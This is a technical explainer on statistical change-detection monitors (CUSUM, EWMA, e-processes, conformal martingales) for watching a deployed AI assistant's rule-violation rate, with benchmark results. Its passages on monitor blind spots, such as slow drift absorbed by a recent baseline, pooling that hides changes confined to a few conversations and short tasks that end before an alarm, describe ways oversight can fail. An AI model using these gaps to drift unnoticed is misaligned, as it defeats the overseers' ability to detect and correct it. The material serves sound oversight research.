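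The "constant multiple" is large enough to be a serious practical problem. With standard constants for scores of 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm stops at r = 8,192 only if the two averages differ by more than 18 percentage points. To detect a doubling from 2% to 4%, it would need nearly three million answers at each rate. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) presents an algorithm that estimates the chance error from the data, which gives tighter bounds when the distribution is simple. This should help with rare violations, whose variance is far below the worst case.

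Mazzetto and Upfal also proved a lower bound for binary classifiers, so no algorithm can improve on the general form of the result. For any algorithm, there is a sequence of distributions within the given drift limits on which, with probability at least 1/8, its error is at least of the same order as that of the best window.

### The delay that no method can avoid

This limit arises because an overseer has little evidence to work with just after a change. Suppose it knows that the violation rate either stayed at 2% or rose to 4% exactly 50 answers ago, and considers both equally likely. Those 50 answers would contain one violation on average in the first case and two in the second. The best possible rule infers a rise from two or more violations, and it is wrong 33% of the time. With 500 answers since the possible change, the best rule is still wrong 9% of the time. A real monitor isn't given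 the date of the change or the new rate, so it needs more evidence than this.

Halving the size of a change quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. A two-point rise equals one standard error after 49 answers, but a half-point rise takes 784. Until then, a method sensitive enough to shorten its memory for such a small rise would also shorten it for ordinary noise.

A small undetected change barely distorts the estimate, but the extra violations can still harm users. Reading a larger share of the answers shortens the calendar time needed to detect such a change, but adjusting how much history the monitor keeps does not.

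## How can a monitor check after every observation without raising constant false alarms?

An ordinary 5% significance test gives a false alarm for one unchanged system in twenty if the overseer runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. A monitor runs the test repeatedly, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows. Suppose the assistant keeps breaking its rule in 2% of answers, and the overseer reads 100 answers a day and tests every evening whether the share of violations to date differs from 2%. By a normal approximation, the probability of at least one false alarm is 19% after 10 days, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. If the overseer tests each day's answers separately, that probability passes 50% within two weeks.

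If a monitor repeats an ordinary significance test after every observation, the probability of a false alarm keeps rising toward 100%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who watches a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. In *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, a rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset.

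The overseer could divide the 5% among the tests, for example by giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². The hundredth test may then raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.000003. This is stricter than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to coincide. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared such corrections with a method based on betting, which gave tighter bounds throughout.

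### A bet against "the rate is at most 2%"

Suppose the overseer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets it against the claim that the violation rate is at most 2%. Each violation doubles the money, and each compliant answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. These two multipliers are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses for a rise from 2% to 4%. They average 1 when the violation rate is 2% and less than 1 when it is lower, so the overseer can't expect to profit while the claim is true. After 100 answers with 2 violations, the overseer has 2² × (0.96/0.98)⁹⁸ dollars, or about 53 cents. With 4 violations it has $2.21, and with 8 it has about $38.

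The running balance is an e-process. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an e-process as a quantity that never falls below zero and that, if the claim is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at whatever moment the overseer stops. The overseer can use everything seen so far to decide when to stop, but not future observations.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, gives the alarm threshold. If the claim is true, the probability that the balance ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the overseer stops betting as soon as it has 20 dollars, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. The expected final balance is then at least 20q but can't exceed 1, so q is at most 1/20. An overseer that raises an alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every answer for years. In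 this example the chance is about 4%, because the balance usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

This guarantee holds even when answers depend on each other, as long as the chance of a violation, given all earlier answers, never exceeds 2%. Violations that come in pairs break this condition, because the second is certain once the first has occurred.

The bet also works for scores between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 1 + λ(x − 0.02), where x is the score and λ, about 1.02 here, sets the size of the stake. The multiplier's average is at most 1 whenever the average score is at most 0.02, whatever the distribution of scores. The overseer may change λ based on past scores, provided it chooses each value before seeing the next score and keeps it between 0 and 50 so that the balance can't become negative.

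### Why an old bet reacts late

If the assistant breaks its rule in 4% of answers from the start, the balance reaches 20 dollars after about 410 answers on average. A later change takes much longer to detect, because the balance usually shrinks while the rate is 2%, even though rare large wins make the bet fair on average. The logarithm of the balance is the same running sum that CUSUM keeps from falling below zero. Here the sum has no lower limit, so after 10,000 answers at 2% the typical balance is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ dollars.

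The remedy is to keep starting new bets. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, starts one at every observation, with a stake of 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars for the k-th. These stakes add up to exactly one dollar over an unlimited future, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The overseer needs to store only that total, M:

M ← (M + newest stake) × multiplier of the newest score

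After 10,000 answers, a new bet starts with a hundred-millionth of a dollar and has to grow two-billion-fold to reach 20 dollars by itself. That sounds hopeless, but the money grows exponentially after a change, and neighboring bets grow with it. The average delays are roughly as follows:

| Answers at 2% before the rise to 4% | Single bet | New bet at every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 410 answers | 410 answers |
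| 1,000 | 1,200 answers | 1,300 answers |
| 10,000 | 8,400 answers | 1,900 answers |
| 100,000 | 80,400 answers | 2,500 answers |

With a single bet, the delay grows in proportion to the length of the stable period, but with new bets it grows only with the logarithm of that length.

### Never a false alarm, or seldom one?

Shin and colleagues remove the remaining dependence on the date of the change by staking a full dollar on every new bet. The total stake then grows without limit, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The total value of the bets is an e-detector, which means that while nothing changes, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of answers up to then. Raising an alarm at 10,000 dollars therefore gives an average run length (ARL) of at least 10,000 answers. In the running example, the average delay is about 500 answers or less, however late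 the change comes.

When the rates are known and the scores are independent, adding up the bets gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, and taking the largest gives CUSUM. Shin and colleagues extend both to cases in which the overseer can't specify a distribution. They demonstrate this on the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games, assuming only that no game is decided by more than 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector found the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. They recommend adding the bets when there is no specified distribution, because the overseer can't then safely give the CUSUM version a lower threshold.

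Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain that a monitor with a finite ARL is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If the probability of ever raising one were below 100%, some unchanged streams would never trigger an alarm, so the ARL would be infinite. A long ARL alone doesn't rule out an early false alarm, but an e-detector limits this risk. With a threshold of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm within the first m answers is at most m/10,000, or 5% for the first 500.

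The choice of monitor should depend on what the overseer does after an alarm. Suppose the change comes after 42,000 answers, or fourteen months at 100 answers a day. A monitor with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm takes about 23 days to detect a doubling of the rate. The e-detector takes about five days or less, but raises a false alarm every few months. An overseer can easily tolerate that if an alarm only means reading more answers, but perhaps not if it means withdrawing the assistant.

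### Betting without a reference rate

The bet above needs a reference rate of 2%. A conformal test martingale needs no model of the scores at all, only the assumption that before a change they are independent draws from one distribution. (A martingale is the balance of a player in a fair game.) Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe three steps:

1. Give each observation a score, for example the error of a prediction.
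2. Rank the newest score among all scores so far, with ties broken at random, and convert the rank to a number p between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely.
3. Bet that p will be unusually high or low. One simple bet multiplies the money by 1 + (p − 0.5), which averages 1 if nothing has changed.

If the monitor raises an alarm at 100 dollars, it then has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the test data to red wines. With a random forest, the median delay before an alarm was 70 wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error.

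The simple bet works poorly for rare violations. At a violation rate of 2%, a violation gives a p above 0.98, and a compliant answer gives one below it. When the rate doubles, p exceeds 0.98 in 4% of cases instead of 2%, but the bet wins only about 49 cents per dollar each time, and on the other answers it loses slightly more than it gains. It would still lose money steadily, so an overseer should concentrate the bet on the highest values of p.

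A conformal monitor also becomes less sensitive to a change as the new behavior accumulates in its record. After 1,000 answers with a 2% violation rate and 1,000 with a 4% rate, violations make up 3% of the record, so another one looks less unusual than it did just after the change. If the overseer doesn't detect the change soon, it may never detect it. Restarting helps here too. In simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, restarted bets detected late changes up to about 350 times faster than a single conformal martingale.

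Farran tested a restarted conformal monitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor raised false alarms on 3.8% of the streams, within its 5% limit, while four common detectors with default settings did so on more than 89%. ADWIN, which uses an adaptive window, did better, with false alarms on 0.9% of the streams and an average delay of 27 observations after a sudden change, compared with 77 for Farran's monitor. Farran's monitor, an e-process, is slower because its false-alarm guarantee holds however long the stream runs. ADWIN's 0.9% applies only to stable periods of 2,500 observations in this test, but an overseer who can simulate its own scores may reasonably prefer it.

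### Alarms only for harmful changes

A conformal monitor reacts to harmless changes and improvements as well as to harmful changes. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, its balance followed similar paths during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They propose raising an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their monitor computes an upper confidence bound on the original rate from a fixed sample, and a lower bound on the present rate that stays valid under continuous checking. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

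One test used corrupted images of handwritten digits and allowed a classifier's error rate to rise by up to 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently pushed the error rate past that limit, although this was arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye.

Tolerance slows detection. Suppose the assistant's overseer accepts any rate up to 3% and bets on 4%. After the rate rises to 4%, each answer supplies only a fifth as much evidence as in the bet against 2%. Even if the rate is 4% from the start, the alarm takes about 2,000 answers instead of 410.

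When the rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor its average since monitoring began, so a long record of good behavior can hide recent harm. An overseer who cares about present harm should restart this monitor regularly or use an e-detector.

Monitors often have too few human labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge to label many answers and a few human labels to correct the judge's average error. They tested this on a small language model with one human label and 15 machine labels per step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average risk exceeded the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. The machine labels therefore cut only about 30 steps from a delay of about 250, even with an allowed false-alarm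 probability of 25%.

### Uses on AI agents in 2026

Zhou and colleagues apply e-processes to audits in which people choose each test case after seeing the earlier results. These audits test the claim that the system performs well enough in every sufficiently large group of cases. Some audits refuted or supported such claims after as few as 20 observations. However, passing an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any serious weakness.

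*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robots and other controlled systems. A learned function gives each state a danger value that should not rise on average, and the monitor bets on increases. Combining the monitor with a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The false-alarm guarantee covers one run at a time, so at a 5% level, 1,000 safe runs could produce up to 50 false alarms on average.

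Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes letting an agent modify itself only if the change passes an e-process test. On two models, the full set of methods solved four or five more of 52 programming tasks than a control version did. But these runs left out the component that tests changes to the agent's prompts and tools because it was too slow, so they provide little evidence about that safeguard. Sengupta also leaves open whether the guarantees hold when the agent generates the data used to judge it.

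A very short task may end before a monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, most measures detected at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. In another, the monitor needed so much history that it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34. These monitors were not e-processes, but an e-process would also have too little evidence. The bet on a rise to 4% needs at least five violations to reach 20 dollars. Even if the rate is 4% from the first turn, the chance of an alarm within 33 turns is below 1%.

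On a short task, the overseer should therefore bet on a large change. If it bets that the violation rate has risen from 2% to 50%, each violation multiplies its money by 25 and each compliant answer roughly halves it, so two violations in the first six answers are enough for an alarm. But if the rate has risen only to 4%, this bet loses money almost as fast as it would at 2%.

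## Which method detects change fastest at the same false-alarm rate?

Lowering any detector's threshold makes it faster but causes more false alarms, so delays are comparable only between detectors with the same average run length (ARL) between false alarms. At the same ARL, CUSUM and a well-tuned exponential average take about equally long to detect a small, lasting change, and both are much faster than a rule that uses one observation at a time. A better score or a larger sample usually makes more difference than the choice between these two.

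In the running example, a CUSUM detects a doubling of the violation rate faster than a batch rule with the same ARL. At an ARL of 6,500 answers, the CUSUM takes about 360 answers and the batch rule about 470. At an ARL of 107,000, the CUSUM takes about 700 and the batch rule about 2,100. The batch rule with an ARL of 6,500 is faster than a CUSUM with an ARL of 100,000, which takes about 690 answers, but only because the batch rule raises false alarms fifteen times as often.

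An unknown ARL also makes alarms hard to interpret. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, give the example of a detector that raises five alarms in 500 observations. With an ARL of 100, it would raise about five even if the system hadn't changed, but with an ARL of 5,000, most of the alarms are probably real. The same settings can also produce different ARLs on different data. One detector that Ross and colleagues tested had an ARL of 600 on one artificial dataset and 285 on another.

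### From an average to an alarm

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, raises an alarm when the exponential average of the scores moves too far from the baseline rate p₀. The average starts at p₀, and an overseer who wants to detect a rise checks after each score whether

average > p₀ + L × σ√((1 − λ)/(1 + λ))

Here λ is the forgetting factor and σ is the standard deviation of a single score, so the limit lies L standard errors above the baseline. Many papers on these charts use λ for the weight of the newest observation, which is 1 − λ here.

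The overseer usually uses simulation to find the L that gives the desired ARL. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated that for normally distributed observations and an ARL of 500, L should be 3.09 if only the newest observation counts, 3.00 if λ is 0.75, and 2.44 if λ is 0.97. L is lower for a slow average because the average barely changes between observations, so it has fewer independent chances to cross the limit by luck. Rare violations need a higher limit because their distribution is lopsided. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, needed an L of 2.9 for an event rate of 50% (with an ARL of about 8,500) and 4.3 for a rate of 1% (with an ARL of about 15,000).

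Similarly, a window chart counts the violations in the latest n answers, subtracts the expected number np₀, divides by σ√n, and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows that this chart can miss a small shift when n is too small. With a window of 50 observations, the chart quickly detected a shift of one standard deviation but missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. A lasting shift of s standard deviations moves the statistic by s√n on average, which is 7.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

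For the assistant, a rise from 2% to 4% is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. With a window of 50 answers, this shift would move the statistic by only 1.0. Moving it by 4 would take about 780 answers, but a window that long reacts late to a large jump.

Romano and colleagues avoid this choice with the FOCuS algorithm, which gives the same result as running every window length at once. They show that it is also equivalent to running a CUSUM for every possible size of change, so FOCuS is a fast version of the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method. It keeps only the starting dates that could still fit best for some size of change, and their number grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. An ordinary computer can process a million observations in less than a second. The paper develops the method for normally distributed scores.

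### Run lengths for small and large shifts

Lucas and Saccucci calculated average delays for normally distributed observations. The single-observation chart in the table below has an ARL of 500, and the other two have an ARL of 465. The EWMA chart has a λ of 0.867, which suits a shift of one standard deviation. All three charts detect shifts in either direction.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-observation chart | EWMA chart | CUSUM |
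|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 116 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

A single observation is enough to reveal a very large shift, and averaging it with older ones only delays the alarm. Lucas and Saccucci therefore suggest adding a second limit to the EWMA chart, at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations, that applies to single observations. This would work for a judge's raw grades but not for scores of 0 and 1, because a single violation doesn't justify an alarm when an unchanged assistant produces one in every 50 answers.

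The EWMA chart and the CUSUM differ so little that Lucas and Saccucci would choose between them by convenience. The EWMA chart has one weakness, which they call inertia. If the average happens to be near its lower limit when the rate rises, it has to climb back before it can signal, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation grows from about 10 observations to 13. The CUSUM has less of this problem because, when set up to detect a rise, it can't fall below zero.

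The best forgetting factor (λ) for an alarm depends on the size of the shift. At an ARL of 500, it is about 0.95 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 0.63 for a shift of two. Lucas and Saccucci therefore advise choosing λ for the size of shift one wants to detect, not for the best forecasts of past data. Scaling their figures to the assistant's shift of 0.14 standard deviations and an ARL of 10,000 gives a λ of about 0.9965, or a window of roughly 570 answers. An overseer can run one average with this λ for alarms and another with a different λ to estimate the rate.

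Neuburger and colleagues compared charts on yes-or-no outcomes in medicine, which resemble rule violations more closely. Their batch chart used groups of 200 patients and also raised an alarm for runs of moderately high results. All the charts had an ARL of about 14,400 at a baseline rate of 1%. When the rate rose to 2%, the average delay was 1,000 patients for the batch chart, 990 for the EWMA chart and 750 for the CUSUM. When it rose to 3%, the delays were 600, 350 and 320.

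The EWMA chart's λ was 0.99, which is probably too low for the smaller rise. By the same scaling, λ should be about 0.998, which should bring the delay close to that of the CUSUM. The paper reports a much larger advantage for CUSUM at high event rates. For a rise from 50% to 75%, for example, it reports a delay of 50 patients for CUSUM and 160 for EWMA. That gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, under which the exponential average would typically cross the stated limit within about 50 patients.

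Neuburger and colleagues also plotted deaths after bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, where the baseline rate was 3%. The CUSUM raised an alarm in month 9, the EWMA chart in month 12 and the batch chart in month 13. With a λ of 0.995, the EWMA chart would have raised its alarm in month 10. One hospital isn't enough to rank the methods, but the example shows that a poor setting can delay an alarm as much as a poor choice of chart.

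A window that moves with every observation also tends to detect a rise in the rate of a yes-or-no outcome more slowly than CUSUM does, according to the dissertation *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates*.

### Why large benchmarks disagree with the theory

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, either suddenly or gradually over 500 to 2,500 observations. Most of the detectors monitored the errors of a classifier that learned from the same data. SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent values with older ones, most consistently had the best F₁ scores. Even so, SEED's average F₁ ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 across four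 kinds of sudden change.

The EWMA detector came near the bottom, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Lucas and Saccucci, because Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximize F₁ on the other datasets and did not match false-alarm rates. GMA, another detector in the benchmark, is based on the same kind of average as EWMA ("geometric moving average" is an older term for it). GMA found 97% to 100% of the changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct, while the EWMA detector found at most 10% of the changes. Since two detectors based on the same kind of average differed this much, the ranking probably reflects thresholds at least as much as methods.

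The classifier also kept learning after each change, so its error rate could recover before a slow detector raised an alarm. But an assistant that starts recommending doses may well continue until someone intervenes, which gives slow detectors more time to catch the change.

Gradual changes were harder for most detectors. When the researchers gave every example of one class the label of another, ADWIN found 47% of the sudden changes and 27% of the gradual ones, even though the gradual ones allowed more time for a correct alarm.

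In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets and also found gradual drift harder to detect. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM, which flags a significant increase in the error rate, raised few false alarms but reacted slowly.

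The default settings produced very different false-alarm rates. On one dataset, DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms with one classifier and 1,400 with another. So if an overseer replaces the judge, the old threshold will probably give a different false-alarm rate.

Ross and colleagues did give every detector the same ARL (the average number of observations between false alarms), and the differences between detectors nearly disappeared. They reset a classifier after every alarm and measured its accuracy. With a change after 200 observations and an ARL of 600, accuracy on one dataset was between 90% and 92% with every detector they tried. The best ARL in their tests depended on how often changes occurred. When the change came after only 50 observations, an ARL of 100 generally gave better results than 600, because there was little time for false alarms before the change.

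### A hundred turns are too few

An overseer who wants to know whether one conversation is going wrong has far less data than these benchmarks provide. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol tested five detectors on 100-turn dialogues. Each turn reports events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asks about the current state, such as how many crates are left. A program computes the correct answer.

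GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each answered questions in 30 dialogues twice, once with the full history and once with only a correct summary of the current state. With the full history, the models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly but only about 10% of those after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. With the summary, they averaged between 65% and 71% from turn 21 onward. These models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the drop may be much smaller in current systems, but detecting a drop within 100 turns is still just as hard statistically.

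The detectors were CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, DDM and ADWIN. They monitored accuracy and other measures of quality, averaged over the latest 10, 20 or 30 turns. Şenol tried to set thresholds that would cause an alarm in at most 5% of dialogues with constant difficulty. For accuracy under the full history, no threshold achieved this in most configurations, because accuracy collapsed even when difficulty was constant. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no period of normal behavior to calibrate on.

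The measures that don't require a correct answer gave little sign that the model was failing. In GPT-4o-mini's dialogues, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, but the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has the wrong number of crates in its context can reason coherently from that number and give the same wrong answer every time.

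Şenol also replayed a separate experiment on math problems as a stream in which the models' own earlier replies were suddenly added to their context. The best detector configuration found 6.7% of these changes, hardly more than the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

The summaries removed the general collapse and left only the scheduled changes in difficulty, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. The original monitors could not raise an alarm before turn 40, so Şenol later tried a CUSUM without this delay, using turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, it detected 13 of 18 accuracy changes in that model and raised no false alarms in 12 unchanged dialogues. With the same thresholds, it detected 14 of 18 changes in Llama-3 but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues. A CUSUM on logical coherence, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers,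 detected 5 of 18 changes in each model.

ADWIN raised no alarms at first because the program had left the variance term out of ADWIN's threshold. Şenol corrected the error and reran the affected analyses, and no conclusion changed. Checking only the false-alarm rate would miss such an error, since a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. An overseer should also insert an artificial change into a stream of realistic length and see whether the detector finds it.

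Even a correct implementation of ADWIN is unlikely to detect a change in such short streams. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and 50 turns are compared with the next 50, its variance-based threshold at a δ of 0.05 is about 0.63, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% would not reach it.

### The smallest drop a monitor can detect

Şenol derived a simple bound on what a window can reveal. Suppose the overseer averages n independent answers and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The threshold then has to lie 1.645 standard errors below the old accuracy. To catch a real drop 80% of the time, the new accuracy has to lie another 0.842 standard errors below the threshold. The smallest detectable drop is therefore

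(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁)/√n

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the change. With 20 answers and an old accuracy of 0.8, the drop has to be about 0.24, which means that accuracy falls to 0.56.

Pooling the same turns from several dialogues increases n. The bound above is for a single check, but a monitor that runs after every turn from 34 to 100 makes 67 checks and needs a stricter threshold. Şenol also simulated the actual detectors and recorded the drop they could detect within 33 turns in 80% of cases.

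| Dialogues pooled | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The middle column divides the 5% equally among the checks, which is somewhat too strict because successive windows overlap.

The same formula works for a rise in violations. The assistant's overseer needs about 390 answers to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in a single check. No ordinary conversation is that long, so the overseer has to combine conversations.

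Pooling works well when a change affects every conversation, as an update to the model might, but it can hide a change that affects only a few. If accuracy falls by 0.24 in one of 18 pooled conversations, the average falls by only 0.013, far less than the 0.05 that a check can detect. An improvement in some conversations can also cancel a decline in others. If the pool triggers an alarm, the overseer still has to find out which conversations caused it.

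In the simulation, all the pooled dialogues changed at the same turn. Real conversations would go wrong at different turns, so their average would decline gradually even if each one dropped suddenly. The calculation also assumes that the dialogues are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, for example because they share a faulty document, 18 dialogues provide only as much information as about seven independent ones.

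When Şenol pooled six real dialogues at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama-3 and Gemma 3. But each model had only two unchanged pools, and one of Gemma 3's caused a false alarm. Even if two unchanged pools produce no false alarm, the exact 95% upper bound on the false-alarm probability is 78%. An overseer would need 59 unchanged pools without an alarm to bring that bound below 5%.

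### Detecting a hallucination while the model is writing

The time available is shorter still if the overseer wants to stop a hallucination before the user has read it. Itkin's learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations it caught, against a theoretical minimum of about 1.3. The tests used 2,700 answers in which people had marked unsupported passages, and Itkin compared several detectors at the same ARL:

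| Detector at an ARL of 100 tokens | Average delay when it caught the start | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, was the fastest but caught the fewest hallucinations. Ranking detectors only by their delay on the hallucinations they catch favors those that miss the difficult ones. Itkin therefore also calculated an average delay that counts each missed hallucination as undetected until the end of the answer. These averages were 56 to 66 tokens.

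These delays are long for the task because marked passages average about 11 tokens, so many have ended by the time the alarm comes. The false-alarm rate is also high. Answers average about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 means roughly one false alarm per faultless answer. A stricter threshold would delay the alarms or make them rarer.

Itkin broke down the 19.3 tokens that the recurrent network saved over the linear score. Using a nonlinear score for each token saved 12.9, almost three times the 4.5 saved by accumulating evidence with CUSUM. The network's use of earlier tokens accounted for the remaining 1.9, which could be due to chance.

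The score was hard to improve further. Rescaling it made no difference, because the threshold scales with it. Itkin also had the language model answer each question five more times and measured how much these answers contradicted the original. This measurement added information about hallucinations, but the retrained detector was no faster.

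## Should new behavior be compared with a fixed baseline or a recent one?

An overseer of a changing AI system should keep both a fixed baseline and a recent one. To detect a change, a monitor needs to know the rate before it. The running example sets that rate at 2%, but a real overseer has to estimate it from data and decide which data to use. A fixed baseline always uses data from one period of approved behavior, while a recent baseline uses the latest observations and is updated as new ones arrive. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which looks for drift in large streams of business data, uses a moving reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another, partly because the fixed one takes much less computation. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also lists a third kind, which keeps growing as new data arrive.

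A fixed baseline treats every lasting change as a fault. Suppose the assistant learns from its users to quote the doses printed on official package leaflets. The operator is happy with this, but the judge still scores it as a violation, and the violation rate settles at 4%. A CUSUM with a baseline of 2% raises an alarm after about 410 answers. If the overseer restarts it without moving the baseline, it raises another after about 410 more, or about one every four days at 100 answers a day. These are not strictly false alarms, because the behavior did change, but the overseer learns nothing new from them after the first.

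### Agents that learn from one another

In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt demonstrate the problem by simulating five GPT-4o-mini agents with memories. The agents asked one another about 50 facts, ten of which changed from time to time, and stored the answers. At each step, the researchers measured how similar the agents' answers were to one another and to answers from other times, and reduced the state of the whole group to a single number. They then checked whether this number stayed within two or three standard deviations of its baseline average.

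The number drifted steadily below the average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit when the baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, but it stayed mostly within the limits when the baseline was the preceding 200 steps. Nothing had gone wrong with the agents, whose memories favored recent entries and so let them keep up with the changing facts. A group of agents whose memories kept the first answer to each question soon settled into a constant state, which would have suited a fixed baseline, but its accuracy on the changing facts fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

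This is a small simulation with a weak model, and the researchers calculated the group's position from the whole run, including later steps that a live monitor wouldn't have. But the result hardly depends on these details, since any fixed reference becomes outdated if the system is supposed to change.

### How a recent baseline absorbs a lasting change

A recent baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose it consists of the latest w observations, and the average score shifts once and stays at its new level. After j more observations, a fraction j/w of the baseline reflects the new behavior, so only 1 − j/w of the shift is still visible, and after w observations none of it is. Helm and colleagues prove that from then on the chart raises alarms exactly as often as if the shift had never happened. This is because adding the same amount to the newest score and to every score in the baseline leaves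 the difference between them unchanged.

The proof assumes that scores are independent and that a shift moves their distribution without changing its shape. Scores of 0 and 1 don't meet the second condition, because a rise in the share of 1s from 2% to 4% nearly doubles the variance. The alarm rate may therefore settle at a different level, but the old 2% share still disappears from the baseline.

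A recent baseline causes the same problem for CUSUM, even though CUSUM accumulates evidence. With k set 0.89 percentage points above the baseline, as before, the assistant's CUSUM raises an alarm when its sum of x − k reaches about 5.6. Suppose the baseline is the average of the latest 732 answers and the violation rate jumps to 4%. At first the sum grows by an average of 1.11 per 100 answers. But the baseline rises too. After about 406 answers it passes 3.11%, which puts k above 4%, and the sum tends to shrink. By then the sum has gained only about 2.3 on average, so an alarm depends on a chance run of violations. With a fixed baseline, the sum would have kept growing.

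A growing baseline, like the one in the Page-Hinkley test, absorbs change more slowly. If it starts with 10,000 answers, the first 1,000 new ones after a shift move its average only 9% of the way to the new level.

A recent baseline can also absorb hostile change that is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect hostile drift by every adversary. The conjecture is plausible for monitors that use only scores, because a legitimate change and a hostile one can produce the same scores. A person who reads the answers has more information for distinguishing the two.

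### Why adjacent windows miss a steady drift

Slow drift is harder to detect with a recent baseline than a sudden jump is, even when nobody intends the drift. In the earlier example of steady drift, the assistant's violation rate rises by 0.00001 per answer, from 2% to 4% in 2,000 answers, and the best window is 732 answers long. If the overseer compares the latest 732 answers with the 732 before them, the true averages differ by 732 × 0.00001, or 0.73 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is also 0.73 points, from √(2 × 0.0196/732).

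If the rate rises by d per answer, two adjacent windows of n answers differ by dn, and the standard error of their difference is √(2σ²/n). The two are equal when n³ = 2σ²/d², which is also the formula for the window that best estimates the rate. So at any speed of drift, adjacent windows of that length differ by one standard error. If the overseer raises an alarm at three standard errors, a single comparison detects the drift about 2% of the time.

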